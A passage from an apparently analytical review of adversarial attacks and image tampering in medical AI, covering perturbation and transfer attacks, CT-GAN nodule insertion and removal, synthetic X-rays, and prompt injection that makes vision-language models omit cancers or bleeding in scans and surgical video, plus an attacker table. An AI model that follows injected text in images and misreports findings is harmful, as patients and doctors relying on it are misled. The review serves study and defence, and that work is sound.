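The plots show that the loss is steep, but they do not show that network size is the cause. A more direct test would be to train small and large networks on the same scans and attack both. Later results do not clearly support the explanation. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, compared seven network designs and found that VGG16 and VGG19 resisted the attacks somewhat better than the others. These two have fewer layers than most of the others but several times as many adjustable weights.

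Ma and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that software can easily detect attacked medical images. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish clean images from attacked ones using the activity in the network's second-to-last layer, and it achieved an AUC above 0.98 against all four attacks they tried. Comparable detectors often score below 0.8 against some of the same attacks on photographs. The network's response to a clean scan is concentrated in a small region, usually the lesion, so a perturbation spread over the whole image produces unusual activity elsewhere.

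The four attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector, and all worked similarly, following the gradient within a limit on how much each pixel could change. Ma and colleagues expected that a perturbation aimed at the diseased region would be harder to detect.

### Attacking a model that nobody outside can inspect

A hospital's software supplier is unlikely to give an attacker its model. Bortsova and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target model and must compute the perturbations on a surrogate model. They tested two network designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue.

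To check that the perturbation's design caused the drop in performance, they shuffled its values at random among the pixels, so the image contained the same changes in different places. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled version lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01 in any of the three fields.

They then compared models pretrained on everyday photographs with models trained from scratch, starting with random weights. The target and the surrogate were trained on the same medical images. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over the one-step attack and PGD.

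| Target | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained | From scratch, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| From scratch | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | From scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
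| From scratch | From scratch, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For retinal images, sharing the pretraining mattered more than sharing the design. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate of a different design lowered the AUC to 0.24, while those built on a surrogate of the same design trained from scratch lowered it only to 0.80. The effect was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph nodes. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the benefit of pretraining followed the same order. It had improved the retinal classifiers a lot, the chest X-ray classifiers a little and the lymph node classifiers not at all. If this pattern holds more widely, the developers who benefit most from pretraining also take on the most risk from it.

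Knowledge of the training data helps the attacker too. When the surrogate shared the target's design but was trained on other patients from the same collection, its perturbations were substantially less effective in all three fields. Halving the surrogate's training set weakened them further for retinal and chest images. When the designs also differed, training on other patients made a substantial difference only for retinal images.

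In a further test, the targets were trained on about a tenth as many images, and the surrogates were trained on images from different patients. The attacks had hardly any effect on targets trained from scratch, but the pretrained targets were still vulnerable. But both sets of patients came from one public collection. A supplier's private scans, from other hospitals and machines, would probably differ more from anything an attacker could download.

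Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacker had almost ideal conditions by comparison, using a model that shared the target's design, pretraining and, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, training data. The attack's near-total success on retinal images agrees with the AUC of 0.00 in the table. The 0.24 figure better represents an attacker who has to guess the design, though even that attacker knows the training images.

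The one-step attack transferred better than PGD on retinal photographs. For models trained from scratch, it lowered the AUC to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PGD. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the one-step attack also survived printing better than iterative attacks did.

Some recent work does not use a surrogate model. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, added random noise to skin images, either over the whole picture, under a soft-edged mask, or only within the lesion outlined by a segmentation program. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%. Because random noise is not designed to cause a wrong answer, the experiment is better evidence of how the classifiers would handle a poor image than of how they would handle a deliberate attack. Still, an attacker could add such noise without any knowledge of the model.

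### Universal perturbations

PGD needs a new calculation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, ρ, that changes the model's answer, C(x), on most images x it is added to. The attacker looks for a ρ no larger than a limit ξ for which C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x) on as many images as possible.

Hirano and colleagues start with a blank pattern. Their program picks a training image at random, computes a one-step perturbation for it and adds the result to the pattern, keeping the total within the limit. It repeats this for the next image, and goes through the training set up to 15 times. The pattern accumulates changes that help mislead the model on many images, while those that help on only one tend to cancel out.

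They tested the method on images of skin lesions, cross-sectional scans of the retina (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) and chest X-rays. The untargeted pattern changed Inception v3's answer on 92% of skin images, 70% of retinal scans and 82% of chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed it on 14%, 1% and 2%. These rates cover all test images, including those the model originally got wrong.

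The targeted patterns could be fainter. For skin images, the limit works out to about 3 levels out of 255 for a typical colour value. With a pattern aimed at "mole", the network classified 93.3% of all skin images as moles, compared with 65.6% under random noise. The 93.3% overstates the effect because about two-thirds of the test images were moles to begin with. The network classified 77% of the melanomas as moles. A pattern aimed at "normal" caused the chest classifier to classify 92% of the pneumonia cases as normal.

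An attacker with access to the software that passes images to the model could add such a pattern to every scan without further calculation. But the attacker would need a pattern made for the right model. The untargeted patterns made for Inception v3 changed the answers of other designs on about 45% of skin images, 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of retinal scans. The targeted patterns worked no better on other designs than no pattern at all. All seven designs shared the same pretraining and medical images. Those conditions had helped the image-by-image attacks of Bortsova and colleagues to transfer, so a single pattern for all images seems to depend more on the particular network than attacks calculated for each image do.

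### Changing the lesion or the whole appearance

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confines the perturbation to the lesion, much as Ma and colleagues had anticipated. One network outlines the lesion and another, the generator, produces the perturbation in a single pass. A mask then removes any perturbation outside the outline, as in the road-sign attacks.

Training rewards the generator for making the surrogate answer wrongly, shifting the regions on which the surrogate relies, and keeping the texture the same. The program measures texture by recording whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is lighter or darker than that pixel. Shifting the regions is meant to help the attack transfer to other networks, on the theory that different networks rely on similar parts of a lesion.

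Li and colleagues tested four network designs as surrogates and targets. With two classes, the average success rate was 89.0% on retinal photographs but only 37.4% on skin images. These rates probably overstate the attack's effect on unseen models, because images were included if the surrogate classified them correctly before the attack, even if the target did not. If a target misclassifies 15% of clean images, many of those mistakes count as successes.

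The paper also gives two different values for ε, 0.01 and 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, these correspond to changes of about 2.5 and 25 levels out of 255, and a dermatologist might well notice the larger change. The researchers measured concealment with a similarity score, which does not show whether Ma and colleagues' detectors would miss the altered images, or whether a doctor would still see the same disease in a lesion whose pixels had all changed.

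*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* gives up the limit on individual pixels. The method sends the X-ray through a diffusion model and changes the wording that guides it:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a shorter set of numbers, z₀.
2. The program mixes in random noise n, giving z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · n. The closer a is to 1, the more of the original X-ray remains.
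3. The diffusion model estimates the noise and removes it, guided by a short text prompt that describes a chest X-ray and contains one invented word.
4. A decoder turns the result back into an X-ray, and the classifier scores it.
5. The program uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust how the prompt is encoded, and repeats the process until the answer is wrong.

The attack leaves the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged. Its changes to the image tend to look natural rather than like added noise, as with the diffusion-based attacks on object detectors. The attacker needs the classifier's gradient, so this is a white-box attack.

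The attack lowered the AUC of three classifiers for detecting a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. For a larger set of diseases, it lowered the AUC from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49. The researchers report that it did more damage than the one-step attack, PGD or a third standard method, while changing the images less.

However, the standard attacks were suspiciously weak. PGD lowered one classifier's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, although Finlayson and colleagues had used it to reduce a chest classifier's AUC to 0.000. The one-step attack added visible noise and still left the first classifier with an AUC of 0.73. The comparison therefore shows only that diffusion beat these particular versions of the other attacks, not that it is the stronger method.

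The more important question is whether the X-rays still show the same disease. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with many diseases. The clinician read the other 26.2% in the second test differently, so some of these images may be content tampering, and the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Some of the disagreement could also arise because doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. It would help to have the clinician reread unaltered X-rays, and to test the classifiers on images passed through the diffusion model with an ordinary prompt.

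### Words that the model follows or believes

Some medical models read text along with the image, which can protect them against pixel attacks, but an attacker can alter the text too. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) combined a chest X-ray classifier with a language model that reads the accompanying report. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. A PGD attack on the X-ray lowered the image classifier's score from a usable level to zero, but the combined model's score fell only from 93.7 to 92.3. When the researchers replaced words in the report with synonyms, the combined model's score fell to 33.0.

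This is limited reassurance about pixel attacks, because the text included the radiologist's findings and conclusion. The combined model could get the answer from the report even if the X-ray had been altered. Software that reads a scan before a doctor does has no report to use.

An attacker can target a vision-language model by putting text in the image itself. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone adds text to a model's input to override or distort the user's request. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three cases each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides.

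The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. The added text told the model to name the organ but call it healthy. It appeared in the user's typed request, in the image, or in another image sent just before. Text inside an image was written in large, clear letters, tiny letters, or dark grey letters on black, which a person would easily overlook. The researchers repeated every query three times, and a physician checked whether the answer mentioned the lesion.

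The tests ran between June and September 2024. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that lesions missed without the added text were also missed with it.

| Model | Lesions missed, no added text | Lesions missed, added text | Detectable lesions hidden by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
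| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the miss rate with the attack minus the miss rate without it, which gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. This makes Reka Core look more resistant than it was, because it already missed so many lesions without the attack that fewer were left to hide.

Dark grey letters worked about as well as clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, switching from clear to dark grey letters reduced the share of missed lesions from 69% to 14%, possibly because the model could not read the grey ones. A reminder to follow the highest ethical standards lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not solve the problem either. The study included only 18 cases, all of them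 cancers, so it cannot show how easily text would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

The text in that study was an instruction, whereas the melanoma study by Güler and colleagues used the single words "benign" and "malign". A model whose answer follows these words is treating them as evidence about the lesion. A filter that looks for commands in an image would miss them because they aren't commands. Labels like these also get into files without any intent to deceive, for instance when somebody screenshots a teaching case or exports a scan with its annotations.

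Güler and colleagues also tried putting the word in the file's metadata instead of in a corner of the image. This left the pixels unchanged, so a doctor looking at the image would see no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 then answered correctly in one of 156 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in none.

This result is surprising because a website may strip out metadata before the model receives the image. The researchers used the public web interfaces in April 2026 and could not trace how the word reached the models. Sending the same files through a programming interface, where the tester has more control over the input, would help explain it. Adding the correct word would also be a useful test. If accuracy then rose to nearly 100%, the models would be copying the label instead of assessing the lesion.

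Repeating the question does not expose the manipulation. On clean images, the models' answers conflicted across three attempts for 15% to 25% of lesions. With the added word, they conflicted for at most 2%, so a user who treated consistent answers as more reliable would trust the manipulated ones more.

### Surgical video and newer models

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video, using 100 clips and eight kinds of task, such as finding polyps, spotting a sponge or needle, and judging the surgeon's skill. False text appeared briefly near the start or end of the clip, for part of it, or throughout. The table gives the share of correct answers.

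| Model | No text | Briefly, near start | Briefly, near end | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 16% |

The researchers looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that did not. Text denying the bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Text falsely asserting bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as ordinary device information was usually less effective than an obvious caption, but it worked just as well on o4-mini-high.

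When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict, the false text also caused errors in those assessments. Assessing these features first raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. A doctor who checks the model's reasoning may therefore find a consistent but false description of the video, and would have to look at the video itself.

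All four models kept more of their accuracy on the clips with visible bleeding than on average across the tasks. They had also been better at recognizing bleeding to begin with. This suggests that added text influences a model most when it can interpret little of the image. That may partly explain why one word was enough in the melanoma study, where the models' accuracy started at about 60%.

Güler and colleagues tested the newest models of the three studies, in April 2026. Developers have released newer ones since, so the failure rates may not hold for current models. The results also do not show steady progress from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted false text better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same clips, but Claude Opus 4.7, almost two years newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the wrong diagnosis nearly every time. That result came from a different task and a different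 kind of text.

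## Fabricated or erased disease that misleads the doctor too

If an adversarial perturbation makes software label an obvious tumour "healthy", the radiologist who opens the scan can overrule the software. Content tampering removes this safeguard. Once somebody has erased the tumour, "healthy" is the correct reading of the image, so the radiologist will probably reach the same conclusion as the software and may even be more confident because the two match.

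Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an edit to only the diseased area is also harder to catch than a fully generated replacement image. The edit leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged, while the anatomy in a generated image may not match the patient's earlier scans and notes.

### How CT-GAN alters a lung scan

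The best-known demonstration is *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), which describes a program that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. Nodules are small round lumps, and the larger ones can be cancer.

The program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed.

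A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), far more than the GANs of the time could handle, so the program works on a small part of it:

1. It cuts out a block around the chosen spot and rescales it to a cube of 32 voxels a side.
2. It blanks the middle of the cube, an eighth of its volume.
3. The generator fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings.
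4. The program restores the block's original proportions and blends it back into the scan.

Whether a generator adds or removes disease depends only on its training examples. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills every blanked-out region of a scan with a large nodule. They trained another on benign specks smaller than 3 mm, so it fills the region with lung that looks healthy. The examples came from 888 public scans. Only 169 nodules were the right size for the first generator, but flipping, shifting and rotating them produced 11,323 examples.

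The blending in step 4 is a weighted average:

new voxel = w × generated voxel + (1 − w) × original voxel.

For an added nodule, the weight w is close to 1 for dense tissue in the middle of the block and close to 0 for air or near the edges. CT density is about −1,000 for air and 0 for water. Suppose the generator puts nodule tissue with a density of 0 where the patient had lung at −800. If w is 0.9, the new value is −80, which looks like nodule. If w is 0.1, the new value is −720, which still looks like lung. The nodule therefore fades into the patient's tissue without a visible border.

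Rescaling also blurs the block, and a smooth patch would stand out in a grainy CT scan. The program hides the blur by adding random noise, at a strength measured from the original block. This noise only imitates the scanner's grain, but it may be why people often mistakenly describe CT-GAN as an attack that uses adversarial noise. CT-GAN does not use the diagnostic model's gradient, query the model or train a surrogate for it. The model and the radiologist both report cancer because the scan now shows a nodule. Mirsky and colleagues add to the confusion by calling CT-GAN "an effective adversarial machine learning attack".

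Training a model to ignore small perturbations is no defence against CT-GAN, because even a model that analyses the altered scan without error will detect the added nodule. The attacker also does not have to worry about whether the attack transfers from one model to another.

### Three radiologists and a screening model

Mirsky and colleagues hired radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The researchers also ran a model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017. The table counts each radiologist's reading of each patient separately.

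| Scans in the first trial | Radiologists | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with nodules added | Found cancer in 89 of 90 readings | Found cancer in 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Found none in 81 of 90 readings | Found none in 26 of 30 |
| 10 untouched, with cancer | Found cancer in 29 of 30 readings | Found cancer in 10 of 10 |
| 10 untouched, healthy | Found none in 30 of 30 readings | Found none in 10 of 10 |

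The radiologists' readings of the untouched scans show that they were competent and paying attention. They thought about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all needed some follow-up. One radiologist noticed some noise where the program had removed a nodule, but nobody reported anything else unusual.

In the second trial, the researchers explained the attack to the three radiologists and asked them to find the tampering in 20 new scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of those with cancer removed (13 of 15), though the sample was small.

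The paper also gives a second set of figures, 70% and 90% instead of 60% and 87%. The difference would be explained if the higher figures count the screening model as a fourth reader that was wrong every time, since 9 of 15 then becomes 14 of 20, and 13 of 15 becomes 18 of 20. The paper's two sets of figures for the first trial (99% and 94%, or 99.2% and 95.8%) differ in the same way. A warning cannot help the software, so 60% and 87% are the better estimates for forewarned doctors. For removals in the first trial, the paper's text gives the model's failure rate as 100%, but its counts, used in the table above, give 87% for the model and 90% for the radiologists.

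The warning helped more against added nodules than against removals. A suspicious reader can examine an added nodule, but a removal leaves only ordinary-looking lung. In 30 judgements about places where the program had removed a nodule, the radiologists recognized the removal twice. They also reported five removals in unaltered healthy scans.

To check whether an attacker needs a GAN, the researchers pasted in real nodules copied from other patients. They showed ten scans altered this way and ten with genuine cancer to one of the radiologists, who correctly called all ten altered scans fake but also called three of the genuine ones fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong grain. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this failure with CT-GAN, which they describe as succeeding nearly every time. The 60% from the second trial is a fairer comparison, because the radiologist in the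 pasting test knew to look for fakes and those in the first CT-GAN trial did not. It still favours CT-GAN by a wide margin.

### The hospital test

With a hospital's permission, the same team tested whether an intruder could reach scans before a radiologist read them. They placed a small device on the network between a CT scanner and the archive, scanned a medical dummy, and intercepted the images. The images crossed the network in readable form, even over a connection that used an encryption protocol. The hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

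The access test took place at one hospital several years ago and did not involve a real patient's diagnosis. The altered scans in the reader trials came from a public collection, and the radiologists read them as a research task. Mirsky and colleagues therefore demonstrated the access and the deception separately. It is reasonable to infer that an attacker could combine them, at least where a hospital neither encrypts nor digitally signs its scans.

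### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues trained one generator to add signs of cancer to mammograms and another to erase them. They tested the altered images on a classifier they had built, using images from women screened at a Pittsburgh medical centre. The classifier correctly identified 44 of 74 real images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. The attack success rate is based only on these 363 correctly classified images.

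Erasing the cancer changed the classifier's output to "negative" for 42 of the 44 images (95.5%). Adding cancer changed it to "positive" for 209 of the 319 (65.5%). The combined success rate was 69.1%. The classifier's bias toward "negative" may partly explain the difference, since it had already missed 30 of the 74 real cancers.

The classifier separated fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than it separated the real ones. Its AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the altered ones, measured against the diagnosis that each alteration was meant to suggest. Perhaps the generators had learned the most typical features of each class.

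Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast radiologists to judge whether mammograms were real or fake. They did not ask for a diagnosis, so unlike the lung trials, this experiment measures only whether readers can spot tampering. Half of the images were fake. The radiologists first judged 436 images, then studied 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions, with the differences displayed, and finally judged 440 new images. In the table, "Real images doubted" includes the few that a reader was unsure about.

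| Reader's experience | Fakes caught, before training | Real images doubted, before | Fakes caught, after training | Real images doubted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

The share of fakes a reader catches has to be compared with the share of real images the reader doubts, because someone who calls half of all images fake at random will catch half of the fakes. The reader with 13 years of experience caught more fakes after training, but mainly by becoming more suspicious of all images, since the gap between the two shares shrank slightly, from 16 percentage points to 14. The reader with 12 years of experience improved, with the gap widening from 35 points to 48. The least experienced reader ended up doubting real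 images more often than fake ones.

Zhou and colleagues are still hopeful about training, and they argue that false alarms would do little harm compared with missed tampering. That depends on how rare tampering is. Half of the images in their experiment were fake, but in a hospital almost every suspicious-looking mammogram would be genuine.

### X-rays with no patient behind them

CT-GAN needed a purpose-built model, but by 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot to generate an X-ray. Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes two sets of images. One included X-rays of various parts of the body generated by GPT-4o, and the other included chest X-rays generated by RoentGen, a purpose-built model.

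The radiologists first saw the 154 images in the GPT-4o set without knowing why. The 41% widely quoted in news reports for this stage is the share of radiologists who noticed that there were fakes, not the share of fakes they noticed, though the press release's wording could mean either. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) gives the count as seven of the 17 radiologists, and ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) adds that these seven recognized that synthetic images were present. With only 17 readers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

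Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, their mean accuracy was 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the 110 chest X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual accuracy on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92% and was unrelated to years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that one in five synthetic X-rays escaped detection. If that refers to the GPT-4o set, the 75% accuracy means the radiologists must also have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake.

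The radiologists also generally saw in the synthetic X-rays the conditions the images were made to show, such as fractures. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both synthetic and real images.

Results from other reader studies vary widely. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists, none of whom had heard of GANs beforehand, did no better than chance at picking out synthetic heart scans. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a better result for images from an adapted version of the Stable Diffusion image generator. Many researchers who make synthetic images, usually to train other models, never ask a doctor to look at them. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic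 Images in Medical Diagnostic* and found evidence from human readers in only 50.

Images from newer generators may be harder to detect. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested two general-purpose models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays of diseased chests and 1,280 synthetic ones. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones fake. If both kinds had been equally common, their accuracy would have been 68.7%. That is lower than in the GPT-4o test, but the readers and images were different, so the gap does not measure progress in the generators.

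The radiologists caught 56.1% of the X-rays that a model generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when the model also received a real, normal X-ray from another person of the same sex and similar age. The real image supplied plausible anatomy and texture, so the model only had to add the disease.

These detection rates would be of little use in routine practice. If 100 of every 100,000 X-rays were fake, readers as good as these four would flag 45 of the fakes along with about 7,570 real X-rays, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct. An October 2026 report on chest X-rays, listed on AuntMinnie's *Digital X-Ray* page, similarly concludes that neither humans nor language models seem well suited to be the main safeguard.

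### Whole images and edited scans

An entirely synthetic X-ray suits a false insurance claim or lawsuit, where the person who submits the image also supplies the story behind it. There may be no earlier X-ray to compare it with. Tordjman says fakes often look "too perfect", with very smooth bones, straight spines and clean fractures that cross only one side of the bone. But these signs come from particular models, and later models may not produce them. Asking the hospital that supposedly took the X-ray for its own copy is probably more reliable.

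An edited scan of a real patient starts with the right anatomy, but the edit has to agree with the rest of the patient's record. A standard mammogram includes two views of each breast, so a tumour added to one view should appear at the matching place in the other. Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of consistency because they built their X-rays from another person's image and did not need to match a particular patient's history.

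Earlier scans protect better against erasure than against fabrication. A radiologist who sees a large nodule on last year's scan but not on this year's has reason to ask what happened to it. But a fake nodule that appears after a clear scan suggests a new, growing cancer, so the comparison makes it more alarming.

Later tests are more likely to expose an added nodule than an erased cancer. A doctor who sees an added nodule will order more tests, and a biopsy or a scan at another hospital should find nothing there. If an attacker erases a cancer from a scan, the patient may go home without further tests. Repeat scans at the same hospital are a weaker check if the attacker still has access. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could control the size of an added nodule, so an attacker could make it appear to grow from one scan to the next.

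The radiologists in the lung trials and the mammogram experiment judged the images without the patients' histories. Edits might therefore be easier to catch in a clinic than those results suggest, especially for patients with earlier scans. Researchers could test this by repeating the lung trial with each patient's earlier scans and notes available, and asking the radiologists only for a diagnosis.

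## Who would alter a clinical image, and what access they would need

So far, only researchers are known to have fooled skin-cancer apps, chest X-ray classifiers and radiologists. Anyone else would need a reason to alter an image, and would have to find altering it easier than other ways of getting what they want.

### Billing codes and the motive for fraud

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019, makes the best-known argument that someone will alter clinical images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues build on their earlier classifier experiments, but they write mostly about money, and mostly about the United States, where many doctors earn a fee for each service.

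Payment there depends on diagnoses. Doctors and hospitals describe each visit in standard codes, which determine how much the insurer pays once it approves them. Providers try to maximize these payments and insurers try to minimize them, across billions of claims a year.

Software makes more and more of the decisions in insurance and medicine. By 2019, insurers were using automated fraud detectors, increasingly based on machine learning, and many had begun to ask for images and text as proof of claims. The FDA had approved the first AI system that could make a diagnosis without a doctor, and was interested in letting algorithms measure the results of drug trials.

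People can manipulate this software's output by altering its inputs. Researchers had found adversarial examples for essentially every type of model they had studied, and not only for images. In one hypothetical example in the article, a doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and a model changes its rating of the patient's risk of opioid abuse from high to low.

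Healthcare providers already adjust the claims they submit to insurers. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed (upcoding), and some exaggerate the time a patient spent under anaesthesia. Other adjustments involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to use the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended instead coding the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

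Finlayson and colleagues infer that people who now adjust billing codes will adjust images once images affect payment. They describe how this might escalate if an insurer ran every picture of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying to remove the mole. Fraudsters would first send pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer would respond by checking that each picture belonged to the right patient, and the fraudsters would then start perturbing genuine pictures.

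The motive is well documented, but the move from manipulating codes to manipulating images was still a forecast in 2019. A fraudster doesn't need to alter the image as long as the decision rests on the claim itself. In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) trained a generative network to make small changes to real insurance records. The fraud detector classified 99% of the resulting fraudulent cases as legitimate, although the attack used no knowledge of the detector's training data or internals.

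### Choosing the angle

Adding a computed perturbation to a patient's photograph in order to get paid is plainly fraud, but turning the camera may not be. Rotating an image can change a classifier's answer, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle, which puts the choice in an ethical grey zone. The same is true of exposure. Submitting the clearest of six pictures is good practice, but submitting the one that a classifier scores as most suspicious biases the result, even though the file is genuine and nobody has broken into a system.

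The motive for altering an input doesn't establish whether the change corrects a model's mistake or causes one. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and words the record so that the insurer's software will approve it. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, calls this a workaround, an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, whereas an adversarial example is designed to make it commit one. A researcher in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the right answer. For a borderline mole, nobody may know the right answer, so the same altered input could be either.

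Slee also objects that treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the likely attacker, adopts the insurer's point of view. There is indeed little in the *Science* article about insurers as attackers, but the earlier technical paper includes an example. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that official rules require an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer can't change the rule, but it could add a perturbation to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

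### Seven possible attackers

Few attackers would know the model's internals, but many could still prepare an attack. *When Background Matters* (2026), a paper on medical vision-language models, assumes a black-box attacker who knows roughly how the software resizes and adjusts images and uses freely available models as surrogates for the target model.

The table compares seven attackers. Its last column gives an easier way to reach the same goal.

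| Attacker and goal | Point in the image's path | Access and knowledge needed | Would a person notice? | Simpler way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who wants reassurance, or evidence for a claim | Before or during capture | Own skin and phone; no knowledge of the model if retaking the picture is enough | Often nobody else looks | Photograph another mole, or invent the result |
| Clinician or clinic that wants payment | Capture, or the file before the clinic sends it | Normal control of camera and file; a surrogate model for a computed perturbation | Unlikely in borderline cases | Upcode, or send another patient's image |
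| Trial sponsor that wants a better result | Scans taken after treatment, before analysis | The files, and the measuring software or a surrogate | Unlikely if each change is small | Leave out patients who did badly |
| Insider with a grudge or a mistake to hide | Archive, workstation or report | An existing login; an image generator for content tampering | Perhaps, if earlier scans disagree | Edit or delete the report |
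| Outside intruder who wants to harm one person | Hospital network or archive | A way in, the right patient's scan and enough time before the reading | Perhaps, if earlier scans disagree | Edit the report, or swap patient names |
| Extortionist who wants a ransom | Archive and backups | Write access to many scans, or a believable claim to have it | The hospital knows of the threat but not which scans to trust | Encrypt the servers, or steal data |
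| Software supplier that wants its product to look good | Between the archive and the model | Every image it receives, and full knowledge of the model | No, because the radiologist's copy stays the same | Change the model's threshold, or publish only good results |

A patient might want a wrong diagnosis in order to sue over it. *Medusa* (2025) attacks systems that look up similar cases before writing a diagnostic report. One motive it gives is to fabricate evidence of misdiagnosis for a claim against a hospital.

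The trial sponsor has the most money at stake. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median revenue of a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. A trial might count a tumour as responding to treatment if software finds that it has shrunk by at least 30%. A tumour that shrinks from 50 mm to 36 mm has shrunk by 28%, so it would count only if a perturbation made the software measure 35 mm instead. A radiologist who checked by hand could easily differ from the software by a millimetre, so the check would not expose the change. But the sponsor would need to alter the measurements of enough patients to change the trial's outcome, always in the same direction, and a second measuring program might reveal that bias.

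### A clinic that wants a procedure approved

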